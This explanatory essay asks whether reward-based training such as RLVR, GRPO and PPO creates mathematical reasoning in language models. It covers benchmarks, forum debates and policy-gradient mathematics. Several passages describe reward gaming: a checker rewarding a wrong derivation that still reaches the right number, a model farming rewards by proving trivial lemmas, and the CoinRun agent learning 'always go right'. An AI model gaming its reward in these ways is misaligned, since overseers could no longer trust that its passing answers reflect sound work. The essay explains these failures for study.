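# Can Incentives and Reward Produce Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models?

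## What the question means: training, reward and mathematical reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its output on some measure. For most of training, that measure is how well the network predicts existing text. Later, it is often whether the network's answers to problems are correct. The resulting models solve school exercises, write Olympiad proofs and settle research problems, but people disagree about where this ability comes from. Some think that training for correct answers can create mathematical reasoning. Others think that it can only bring out abilities the network already has, or that the result is not reasoning at all.

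The debate borrows its vocabulary from psychology and economics, so the terms need care. A reward is a number that a program computes from a model's output and uses to change the model's parameters. The model does not receive anything it could enjoy or save. "Incentive" is an even vaguer term, meaning that an ability would improve the model's score if the model had it.

### One school problem, three stages of training

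Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many clips does she sell altogether? The answer is 72. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju, Bavarian and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It can illustrate every stage of a model's training.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several 2025 models that were pretrained on 15 to 27 trillion tokens. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a passage, and the training program computes a penalty, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually follows. Suppose that one page contains Natalia's problem with a solution, and the text has reached the words "half of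 48 is". If the network gives "24" a probability of 10%, the loss at that point is about 2.3. At 90% it is about 0.1. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "24" more likely. It does the same for the next word of a recipe. Still, a network that can halve 48 will predict this page better than one that cannot, so pretraining already provides an incentive to do arithmetic.

Pretraining produces the base model, which continues text. This is not quite the same as answering questions. After Natalia's question, the model may produce a solution, or it may produce another exercise, because textbooks often print exercises one after another. The network outputs probabilities for the next token and the software draws a token at random according to them, so the same question can lead to a good solution on one attempt and nonsense on another.

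Fine-tuning on worked solutions uses the same prediction task, but on a much smaller and better chosen body of text. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, each with a solution in ordinary language. *Dual-Track CoT* (2026) reproduces the solution to the Natalia problem, which calculates 48/2 = 24 for May, adds 48 + 24 = 72, and ends with four hash signs before the final number. After enough such examples, the model reliably responds to a question with a solution in this format. But this is training by imitation, and the loss covers every token of the example. A model that puts most of its probability on multiplying 48 by 1.5, which is correct and shorter, incurs a high loss because the example uses a different method.

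Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers instead of having it imitate examples. In Lambert's description, the model writes several answers to each of many problems, a program checks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the answers that passed more likely. The cycle then repeats, often on the same problems. For Natalia's problem, the checker only needs to compare the number after the marker with 72, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way. RLVR can go through a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times, compared with once or twice for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model also improves on problems outside the set.

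The checker rewards any attempt that reaches 72, even through faulty reasoning, as an invented batch of eight attempts shows. Three attempts halve 48 and add the result to 48. One multiplies 48 by 1.5. Two stop at 24, the figure for May alone. One reads "half as many" as "twice as many" and gets 144. The last mixes up the months, putting 24 clips in April and 48 in May, and still gets 72. Five attempts earn a reward of 1, and the update makes all three of their routes to 72 more likely, including the one that mixes up the months. If none of the eight had reached 72, every reward would be 0, and this simple version of the method would have no successful answer to reinforce, however useful the ability to solve the problem might be. Much of the dispute about reinforcement learning concerns that case.

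The lines a model writes between the question and its final answer are its chain of thought. Writing them helps it reach the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "24" for May, only one addition remains. On hard problems the chain can run to thousands of tokens. In plain RLVR, though, the checker extracts the final answer and ignores the chain, which is why the muddled solution was rewarded.

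### Tests of mathematical ability

GSM8K consists of school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Balunovic, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, described it as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. When scores are that high, errors in the test itself begin to matter. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that some contractors were hired to write the problems and others to solve them, and that a problem was kept only if the two answers agreed. *KisMATH* (2025) still found 11 wrong answers in the key and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 of the test problems. Training on problems with errors like these would reward wrong answers.

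Competition problems with short answers are much harder to solve but just as easy to mark. For instance, the answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, are whole numbers between 0 and 999. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes how MathArena expanded into a platform that continually tests new models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the AIME and on a similar contest, the HMMT. The platform also has a set of twelve harder problems, chosen because none of the leading models tested in August 2025 could solve them. By May 2026, the best score on that set was 80%.

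Written proofs are a different kind of test because a grader has to judge the whole argument. Scores have risen very fast. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The best AI score the year before was 35. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, and Huawei also announced a perfect score.

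Tests of research-level mathematics differ in how much they leave for the model to find. The easiest to mark require the model to derive a numerical or symbolic result taken from the abstract of a recent paper; GPT-5.5 got 74% of these right in May 2026. A harder test requires a full proof. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave five AI systems ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, allowed each system 24 hours without human help, and had thirty experts grade the anonymized results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine, and at least one system solved each of the ten. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also holds the record on the research group Epoch AI's index of mathematical tests.

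Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a test of 68 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Models now produce results of this kind, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published a broad range of them on 6 October 2026, all from an unreleased model.

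### What counts as mathematical reasoning

People use "mathematical reasoning" to mean at least three things: getting correct answers, deriving them soundly, and finding new mathematics. Evidence that a model can do one of these can be poor evidence that it can do another.

Correct answers are what the AIME measures and what plain RLVR rewards. By this standard the solution that swapped Natalia's months is a success.

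Sound derivation requires each step to follow from what came before, a far stricter standard because a single bad step can invalidate a long argument. If every step had an independent 90% chance of being right, a ten-step proof would be sound only about 35% of the time. *Hard2Verify* (2025) measured the effect on hard problems by having people grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions from three leading models of that year. The graders marked 58% of the steps correct. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72.

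Those models are now well over a year old, and Olympiad results have improved greatly since then. But a model that writes good proofs for contest problems may still reason unsoundly elsewhere. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test that asks models to prove statements from recent papers that the researchers altered to make them false. A model passes if it objects or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95% on the 2026 USA Olympiad, passed only 38% of the time and otherwise claimed to have proved a false statement. GPT-5.5 reached 72%, and many other models stayed below 20%. One likely reason for the gap between Olympiad and test scores is that an Olympiad problem that asks for a proof almost always has one. The habit of producing a proof on request does no harm there, but it does a lot of harm in research, where the statement may be wrong.

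The modest form of new mathematics is proving or refuting a statement that a human has posed and nobody has settled. A proof checker can confirm success, so in principle it can also supply a reward. The ambitious form includes choosing the question and inventing the concepts needed to ask it. It is hard to see how a program could judge whether a new definition was worth making and return a 1 or a 0, and *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing among the abilities it leaves unmeasured. A report that AI has solved an open problem can therefore be true even if AI has not invented a branch of mathematics.

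### Three claims that people run together

The insufficiency claim is that training will not necessarily produce an ability just because the ability would raise the reward. Telepathy would be useful to social animals, but they have not evolved it. The network must also be capable of the ability, and training must have some way of reaching it. This applies to all abilities, not only to mathematics. No test score can refute the claim, because if a model succeeds, these other conditions were also met.

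The sharpening claim is that RLVR, as laboratories now practise it, increases the frequency of solutions the base model already produces occasionally, but adds none that the base model practically never produces. On this view, training can take a base model from solving Natalia's problem once in eight attempts to solving it nearly every time, but a problem out of the base model's range stays out of range. Lambert lends this some support, describing RLVR as a way to make robust the behaviours that work only sparingly in the base model, and noting signs that the method became workable only with the stronger models of about 2024 onwards. This doesn't prove the claim, because a method can need a capable model to start from and still extend what that model can do. Telling the two possibilities apart requires at least comparing the same model before and after training, with many attempts at each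 problem.

The incapacity claim, the boldest, is that language models cannot reason mathematically, however they are trained. Judging it requires choosing one of the three senses of reasoning. If reasoning means correct answers, the claim is plainly false. If it means sound derivation, the Olympiad and First Proof results show that models can do it, although the test with false statements shows that the ability is uneven. If it means producing new mathematics, OpenAI's results on open problems show that models can do so in a modest form. A determined sceptic can still define reasoning by the process inside the network and say that this process is of the wrong kind, whatever its output. Scores alone cannot settle that version of the claim, and its defenders should say what evidence would.

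People confuse these claims in ordinary argument. For example, one person predicts that models will learn to pose useful sub-problems for themselves, because doing so helps with hard problems. A critic replies that models won't necessarily learn something just because it helps. A listener concludes that the critic thinks models will never learn to do this, but the critic rejected only the reason for the prediction.

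Suppose an engineer applies RLVR to two base models. The first is tiny and answers Natalia's problem with scraps of text. It never reaches 72 in thousands of attempts, so it receives a reward of 0 each time and learns nothing. The incentive was present throughout, and one such failure is enough to establish the insufficiency claim, so she accepts it. The second model is large. Before training, it fails a certain family of problems in every one of many thousands of attempts. After training, it solves most of them, as well as new problems of the same family, with proofs that are correct line by line. She now has good reason to reject the sharpening claim, at least for this training run, and the incapacity claim along with it. She can still accept the insufficiency claim, because it requires only that an incentive can fail, not that it always does.

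A colleague might look at other experiments and accept the sharpening claim but still reject the incapacity claim, arguing that pretraining taught the model to reason before it received any reward. The two claims are hard to hold together. If the base model sometimes produces a sound derivation, and reinforcement learning makes such derivations common, then the model could already reason to some degree. To keep both claims, a critic has to say that reinforcement learning sharpened something less than reasoning, such as a stock of memorized solution patterns.

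## The telepathy argument that an incentive is not enough

In February 2025, Abram Demski asked readers of LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, whether language models had generated any novel insights. He was responding to a post by Cole Wyeth, who claimed that models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about. Demski passed on a rumour about a chemist who got stuck on a synthesis, asked a model, and received a fix he or she could not find published anywhere. Many commenters argued over examples like this one. Others discussed how models might become able to produce novel insights, and one of them brought up telepathy.

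### The prediction and the reply

Thane Ruthenis, whose side of the discussion appears in *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies*, had proposed a stricter test than Demski's. An occasional insight could be luck, so Ruthenis wanted to know whether a model could produce and recognize insights on its own about as often as human scientists do.

The commenter james oofou replied that models could already solve novel problems if a user laid the groundwork and posed the right question, and that they only had to learn to do that part themselves. oofou expected this to happen as models spent more computation on each problem, because a hard question is easier to answer when broken into smaller ones. Wyeth objected that conceptual insight does not work like this, and that many small steps need not add up to unlimited progress.

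oofou then made the prediction more concrete. Suppose that developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on fairly difficult open problems in mathematics, with a program that checks the proofs. The model fails at most of them until it learns to make marginal progress, by tackling simpler cases or working on related questions. Some of these smaller results are new, so the model has learned to pose novel and interesting problems. With more scale, it becomes a superhuman researcher. The ability would emerge, oofou wrote, "because it is instrumental to solving difficult problems".

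Rafael Harth replied, in a comment that also appears in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*, that usefulness is not a sufficient reason to expect an ability to emerge. By the same reasoning, telepathy would emerge as evolution improves organisms, because it would help them socially. Harth granted that usefulness creates an incentive, or more precisely a downward slope in the loss function towards models that have the ability. But the ability also has to be feasible, because the slope makes no difference if no setting of the network's parameters is good at it.

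In the same comment, Harth agreed with oofou that the models of the time could solve novel problems after a user had done most of the work, but considered asking the right question the hard part.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, Harth's reply goes like this:

1. If an ability would improve a system's score, training has an incentive for it.
2. An incentive is not sufficient. Telepathy would help social animals, and they do not have it.
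3. The ability must also be feasible, which means that some setting of the network's parameters has it.
4. The usefulness of posing novel problems establishes only the incentive.
5. It therefore does not follow from usefulness alone that models will learn to pose novel problems.

Training also depends on two conditions that Harth's short comment does not mention. They are additions to the argument here:

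6. The ability must be reachable, which means that training can get from the present parameters to ones that have it.
7. In reinforcement learning, the model must earn the reward at least occasionally.

Harth's wording treats an incentive and a slope as the same thing, which makes it easy to miss that the ability must also be reachable. An incentive exists whenever the ability would improve the score, even if only a model very unlike the present one could have it, whereas a slope exists only if some small change to the present parameters lowers the loss. Since training proceeds by small changes, an ability that would greatly improve the score has no effect on training unless small changes that lower the loss lead towards it.

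Even if all these conditions hold, the ability may not appear. The developers may stop training too early, or the model may learn an easier way to earn the same reward, as in the solution that swapped Natalia's months and still got 72.

### Whether posing sub-problems pays

Arithmetic supports oofou's claim that sub-problems help. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices and a model makes each one correctly half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If the model instead splits the theorem into four lemmas, or intermediate results, with five choices each, and can check each lemma before going on, it needs about 32 tries per lemma, or 128 in all. Real proofs rarely divide so neatly, and finding the right lemmas can be the hardest part, but the model clearly has an incentive to look for them.

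The incentive is weaker for the more ambitious ability in oofou's prediction. When another participant suggested that mathematics should suit reinforcement learning because it has a clear reward signal, Ruthenis pointed out that the signal covers only part of mathematics. A program can verify a proof of a statement that a human has posed, but not that category theory, a very general theory of mathematical structures, is a useful framework. Rewarding proofs encourages a model to develop concepts that shorten the proof at hand, but gives it hardly any incentive to develop a concept whose value appears decades later in another field. oofou therefore needs a separate argument for the step from useful sub-problems to interesting ones.

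### Telepathy may be impossible, but mathematics is not

Telepathy is in one way an unfair comparison, because it may be physically impossible. Havenith (2015), in *Do you see people in the future speaking to each other telepathically?*, considered the strict version, in which a person detects and interprets the electrical signals in someone else's brain. She thought it would never work because the signals are very small and would get lost among the many other small electrical changes in the air. If she is right, the absence of telepathy shows only that evolution cannot produce a physically impossible ability.

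Mathematical reasoning, by contrast, is possible for at least one kind of physical system, since evolution produced mathematicians. The prediction that language models will learn mathematics is therefore much more plausible than the prediction that apes will learn telepathy. Harth's argument still holds, because it requires only one case where an incentive fails. But the telepathy example gives no reason to think that mathematics is another such case.

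The existence of human mathematicians also doesn't establish what a particular network can do. Brains and language models are built differently, and every network has limits on what it can compute before it produces the next token. In a separate discussion about whether models could learn to judge the quality of their own thoughts, someone argued that the human brain is unlikely to have much specialized architecture for this. Harth thought it has a great deal, and that this disagreement was probably a crux. Another participant asked why judging thoughts should be beyond transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when they already handled language, vision and games. Harth acknowledged that the view was poorly supported, but thought it deserved some credit for explaining why the models of the time were not already superhuman.

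Arguments from brain architecture matter much less once a network has the ability. An ability is feasible if some setting of the parameters produces it, so a single success proves feasibility, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the setting yet. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes an early failure on a problem about players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows, but left open whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster. GPT-5.5 made little progress on the open question when Yuen tried it, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof.

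Willison (2026) reported on 1 August that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra to solve ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem and published Lean versions of the results. Willison noted that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. We would need that number to estimate the model's reliability, but the ten solutions are enough to show that it can produce proofs of this kind.

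These successes are also relevant to oofou's more modest prediction. Humans posed the ten problems, but a long proof contains intermediate results, and a model working without human help has to choose them itself. So models have learned, at least to some degree, to set themselves useful sub-problems. This is not evidence that they learned to do so for the reason oofou gave, since they could have learned much of it from human proofs during pretraining.

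### Getting from here to there

An ability can be feasible and useful and still be practically impossible to learn. *kh s shortform* illustrates this with two craters in a landscape where height represents loss. The craters are equally deep and look the same near their lowest points, but a long valley runs down into one, while flat ground surrounds the other. Water from a huge area drains into the crater with the valley, and training that moves downhill ends up there too. Training reaches the bottom of the other crater only if the network happens to start inside it, which few networks do.

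In kh's description, the valley means that building one simple thing already lowers the loss, and building a second on top of it lowers the loss again. kh cites a mathematical result for a toy setting, in which the difficulty of learning a function depends on the largest jump between its parts. For example, a network might be given a row of 100 switches, each set at random to +1 or −1, and asked to predict the product of three particular switches. Knowing one or even two of the three doesn't help, because the product is still +1 half the time. The network has to pick out all three together from 161,700 possible combinations.

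If the target is instead a sum of three terms: the first switch, the product of the first two, and the product of all three, then the first switch alone predicts part of the answer, so the network can learn it and improve. It can then improve again by adding the second switch, and then the third. The last term is the same product that was so hard to learn before. The same network could represent either target, but only the sum lets it learn in steps that each improve its predictions.

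Much of school mathematics, like the sum, can be learned in small steps that each improve prediction. A network that can halve 48 predicts Natalia's solution a little better, even if it can't yet solve the whole problem, and the same arithmetic appears in thousands of other exercises. Telepathy is infeasible, and it may also lack such steps, because if noise drowns out the signals, sensing them slightly better doesn't help an animal. In research mathematics, many theorems have easier special cases, but some proofs depend on combining several ideas that are useless separately.

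### When the reward never arrives

oofou's imagined training run has a gap at this point. The model is supposed to fail until it learns to make marginal progress. But if the checker rewards only complete proofs, marginal progress earns exactly what total failure earns, which is nothing. What saves the story is that the model fails at most of the problems and not all of them. If attempts that use sub-problems succeed more often than the others, the algorithm will reinforce the habit. If no attempt ever succeeds, it can't.

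Small differences in skill decide which of these happens. If a model attempts the earlier proof with 20 choices 100,000 times, without any lemmas, and gets each choice right half the time, there is only about a 9% chance that any attempt will succeed. If it gets each choice right 70% of the time, about 80 attempts should succeed. A model that starts out slightly better therefore has plenty of successes to learn from, while the weaker one will probably have none. Pretraining avoids this difficulty because the loss corrects the network at every token, even if it never gets a whole solution right.

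One remedy is to arrange the problems by difficulty. In *on doing RL against Lean R1-style*, Jiang (2025) proposed that volunteers build a massive collection of Lean problems whose difficulty rises gradually from the AMC 10, an American school contest slightly below the level of models at the time, to open research questions. The model would always have some problems that it could sometimes solve, and learning to solve them would bring slightly harder ones into range. In kh's image of an isolated crater, the easier problems would form a valley leading into it. This works only if the skills needed for one problem help with the next and the collection has no gap in difficulty too wide for the model to cross.

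Rewarding the smaller results directly would also make success more frequent. However, if the model chooses its own lemmas and earns a reward for each one it proves, it can keep earning rewards by proving trivial ones. The developers would need a way to score whether a lemma was worth proving, which raises Ruthenis's objection about missing signals again.

### Who has to prove what

Anyone who makes a prediction has to support it. oofou predicted that the ability would emerge, and so needed some reason to think that all the conditions would hold. Someone who predicts that it will never emerge needs a reason to think that at least one condition fails, and the fact that nobody has yet shown the ability to be feasible isn't enough. Harth made neither prediction and had to show only that oofou's reason was incomplete, which the telepathy example does. A reader who accepts Harth's reply and knows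 nothing else should be unsure what models will learn, not confident that they will fail.

Experiments can test the conditions separately. To test feasibility, an engineer can fine-tune a network on worked examples of a skill. If the network then performs the skill on new problems, suitable parameters exist. She can then try reinforcement learning alone on the original network. If that fails, she can sample many attempts from the original network to help explain why. No successes in 100,000 attempts would suggest that the model never earned a reward during training. A few dozen successes would suggest that some other obstacle lies between the starting parameters and the skill.

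An experiment like this tests one network and one method of training, so a failure does not rule out success with a larger network or a better set of problems.

### Bridges and missing ingredients

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen criticizes a similar way of thinking in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can work out how to do things as broadly and powerfully as humanity has. He often heard people argue that AGI could arrive at any time because the known obstacles to it were gone. But removing obstacles is not enough, just as a bridge carries weight only if someone has done the engineering that makes it stand.

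A person can confirm every condition on a list, including the list above, and still overlook one that nobody thought to include. Raymond Arnold gave a recent version of the argument that Benson-Tilsen rejects, in an exchange recorded in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*. Arnold thought that creativity mostly consists of combining existing concepts and that models already had nearly all the tools for it. He could not see anything missing that extensive training on varied tasks would not supply. He may be right, but being unable to see a missing piece is weak evidence that there is none, especially when nobody fully understands how the finished system works.

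Benson-Tilsen criticizes a related habit of saying that AI just needs one more ingredient, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. He argues that a word like "self-play" covers methods of very different power. In his example, someone believes that current algorithms can learn anything with enough data. AGI then seems close, because self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, generates unlimited data. But a program that plays a board game against its copy is using a much poorer form of self-play than children do, and its success doesn't give AI the richer form. oofou's prediction is open to the same criticism, because proving theorems for a checker is only one part of what mathematicians do when they choose and solve problems.

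Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* examines another possible missing ingredient, better environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a set of tasks and a way to score them. The post accepts that better environments could help, but mostly dismisses the argument that they will suddenly speed up progress. People inside AI companies regularly think new advances are important, and such advances already contribute to the existing trend, so one more is not in itself a reason to expect faster progress.

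### Improving a system without understanding it

The best reply to this scepticism is that people often improve things before they understand why their methods work. Masons built stone bridges that still stand, many centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them. They copied designs that had held and abandoned those that had failed. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point to Benson-Tilsen, that breeders improve the next generation of animals by selecting the ones they like, although they understand almost nothing about what has changed inside them.

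Benson-Tilsen accepts that breeding works like this but says we can learn little about AGI from it. Breeders choose among animals whose genes evolution has already heavily optimized, whereas training has to find its circuits from scratch. He also accepts that designers can expect a new design to work on familiar engineering tasks, because they have earlier designs to draw on.

This answer is stronger for pretraining than for the reinforcement learning that oofou had in mind. Reinforcement learning starts from a base model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including textbooks full of proofs, lemmas and special cases, so it has useful material to select from. By Benson-Tilsen's reasoning, it should therefore work fairly well on mathematics that resembles this material. The doubt remains for mathematics that requires concepts unlike any in it.

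oofou could also have made a better argument from experience. Models had improved on one mathematical test after another as developers trained them further, so they would probably improve at breaking problems down as well. This version does not claim that usefulness guarantees anything, and Harth's telepathy example has no force against it, because there is no record of animals steadily becoming more telepathic. Its weakness is that the past improvements have to be of the right kind. Benson-Tilsen points out that search engines also brought a huge jump in what computers could do. Someone who merely observed that computers were gaining "capabilities" could have drawn the wrong conclusion from them about AGI.

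After Ryan Greenblatt pressed him for something other people could judge, he gave examples of the right kind of improvement, including a model that comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians. He didn't want to count isolated successes, because a short program could define thousands of new kinds of mathematical space by slotting different pairs of properties into one fixed sentence, and some of the definitions would probably be new and useful. The model would have to produce good concepts at a rate comparable to a human scientist's, in a field that needs them. A proof of a problem that humans posed does not meet this standard unless it also introduces such a concept, and even then the concept would be only one of the many he asks for.

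## What a reward does to a model during training

The word "incentive" suggests a learner that knows what it could gain. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), a post by Sam Ringer, explains what is wrong with a common comparison between reinforcement learning and training a dog. If you give a dog a biscuit when it sits on command, it learns over time to do so because it likes biscuits. A computer supposedly learns from its rewards in the same way. Ringer had once misunderstood reinforcement learning in this way too.

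### Selecting parameters

Ringer describes the same cycle of attempts, scores and updates as in RLVR. The updates use gradient descent, the same method of small downhill steps used in pretraining. A developer could feed the reward into the model's input, but common methods don't. Ringer imagines what this would be like for a conscious model. It would wake with no memories, act for a while and black out, then wake again with no memories and slightly different habits of thought, never having received a reward.

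He therefore prefers to think of reward as a way of selecting parameters. He replaces the biscuit example with one in which a breeder asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, even though none of them has ever had a biscuit.

Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game, CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the program still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "always go right" had earned exactly the same reward during training, so the reward did not favour either one.

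One reader objected that the breeding analogy fits genetic algorithms, which copy and mutate successful programs, better than it fits gradient descent. A breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain makes it sit, but gradient descent uses this kind of knowledge, because it computes how a tiny change to each parameter would alter the model's behaviour. The reader proposed a different analogy, in which a trainer watches one dog's brain while it responds to the command, adjusts the brain to make sitting more likely, erases the dog's memories and tries again.

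The training algorithm can compute how the parameters affect what the model writes, but it can't determine which answers the checker will accept without trying them.

Ringer was largely restating an earlier essay by Alex Turner, who holds that reward shapes the computation inside a network and does not by definition become the network's goal. On this view, RLVR strengthens whatever internal steps led to an accepted answer, whether or not they include anything like a wish to be right. Turner has since revised one of his arguments because language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore produce thoughts about rewards, which training could strengthen like any others. He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

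### The policy gradient

The mathematics shows what "strengthens" means. Write π(y) for the probability that the model answers a given problem with the text y, and r(y) for the reward of that text, 1 or 0. The model's average reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible text. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is simply the model's success rate. The trainer needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is a list of slopes that give the effect of a small change in each parameter.

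1. The parameters affect π(y) but not r(y), since the checker gives the same text the same mark whatever the parameters are. So ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).
2. Nobody can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible texts. But the trainer can sample texts from the model, and so can estimate any sum in which each term carries the factor π(y).
3. Calculus provides that factor. The slope of log π(y) equals the slope of π(y) divided by π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y).
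4. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y). This is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y) over answers that the model itself writes.

In practice, the trainer samples some answers and finds, for each one, the direction to move the parameters that would make it more likely. It multiplies each direction by the answer's reward, averages the results, and takes a small step along that average, which is called the policy gradient. A "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses what to do, here the probabilities π.

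The quantity log π(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Pretraining and fine-tuning also increase this kind of sum, so with rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient does the same thing as fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers.

Trainers usually subtract a baseline b from each reward, so the weight on an answer becomes r(y) − b. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to 0. But it makes the estimate of that direction less noisy. If b is the average reward, the update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

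Learning from reward starts slowly when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model has a single parameter, z, and its success rate on one problem is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1%, and about one millionth at one in a million. If each training step changes z in proportion to the slope, reaching 50% takes about 9,000 times as many steps from one in a million as from 1%. This is true even when the slope is known exactly, whereas in real training it has to be estimated from samples.

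### Comparing answers within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from other answers to the same problem. The model writes a group of answers, and the weight on each is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the invented batch for Natalia's problem, five of the eight attempts reached 72. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each success gets a weight of 0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. A rare success has a larger effect, because if only one attempt had succeeded, its weight would have been 2.65 and each failure's would have been −0.38. The full method also limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

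In the basic form of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the answer's weight, so the mistaken line in the attempt that swapped the months becomes more likely, just as a correct line would. Training on many groups of answers can partly correct this, because a habit of mixing up months will usually cause more failures than successes across varied problems. It can't correct a faulty habit that always produces the right number.

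Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and uses its predictions as a baseline. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, which included mathematical problems and long tasks on a computer terminal. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the number of attempts grew, though it needed more of them on harder and longer tasks. A critic can therefore reduce the number of attempts needed, but it can't provide an example of a correct answer if the model has never written one.

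### Groups without a success

If all eight answers fail, every answer's weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸). At one in a million, it happens in 99.999% of groups.

Larger groups help when the model solves a problem 1% of the time. With 64 attempts, nearly half the groups contain at least one success. But at a success rate of one in a million, it takes about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing one. Very easy problems have the same drawback, because the weights are also zero when every answer in a group is correct. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are entirely correct or entirely wrong.

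In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. Each step used 512 problems with 16 answers each, and the main runs lasted 200 steps, so each produced about 1.6 million answers. If the success rate had been one in a million on every problem, an entire run would have produced one or two correct answers on average.

### The best a model can do without straying far

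Many versions of reinforcement learning also penalize the model for moving away from the base model. The penalty discourages odd text that happens to please the checker and helps to preserve other abilities. The trainer then maximizes

average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the base model's probability and the number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

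If the trainer could set the probability of every answer freely, the best choice would follow from a simple balance. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

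With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). For β = 0.2, the factor is about 148. A problem with a base success rate of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1.5 to 1, so the success rate rises to about 60%. A base rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%.

At the optimum, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor. If the base model writes a sound solution to Natalia's problem three times as often as the one that swaps the months but still reaches the correct answer, the ratio stays at three to one. As β approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model with its wrong answers removed, which is the purest form of sharpening.

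The figure of 0.015% depends heavily on β, so the formula doesn't show that a one-in-a-million problem must stay out of reach. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million and the same problem would end up with a success rate of 99.8%. A network also never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so no correct answer is strictly excluded. But the formula only describes the end point of training, and a trainer that never samples a correct answer has no way to tell which changes to the model would lead there.

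### How one problem can help with another

The calculations so far treat each problem separately, as if the model kept a table with an entry for each one. But a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update that makes the model check its arithmetic on an easy problem may also make it do so on a hard one it has never solved.

Cheng and colleagues proved how this works in a simplified model that first chooses a strategy, such as exhaustive search, and then carries it out. When training changes a strategy's probability on the training problems, it also changes that strategy's probability on a new problem. Each training problem contributes the ratio of the strategy's new probability on that problem to its old one, raised to a power that measures how strongly the training problem and the new problem overlap in the network's representation. The model multiplies these contributions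 together and rescales the results so that the strategies' probabilities add up to 1.

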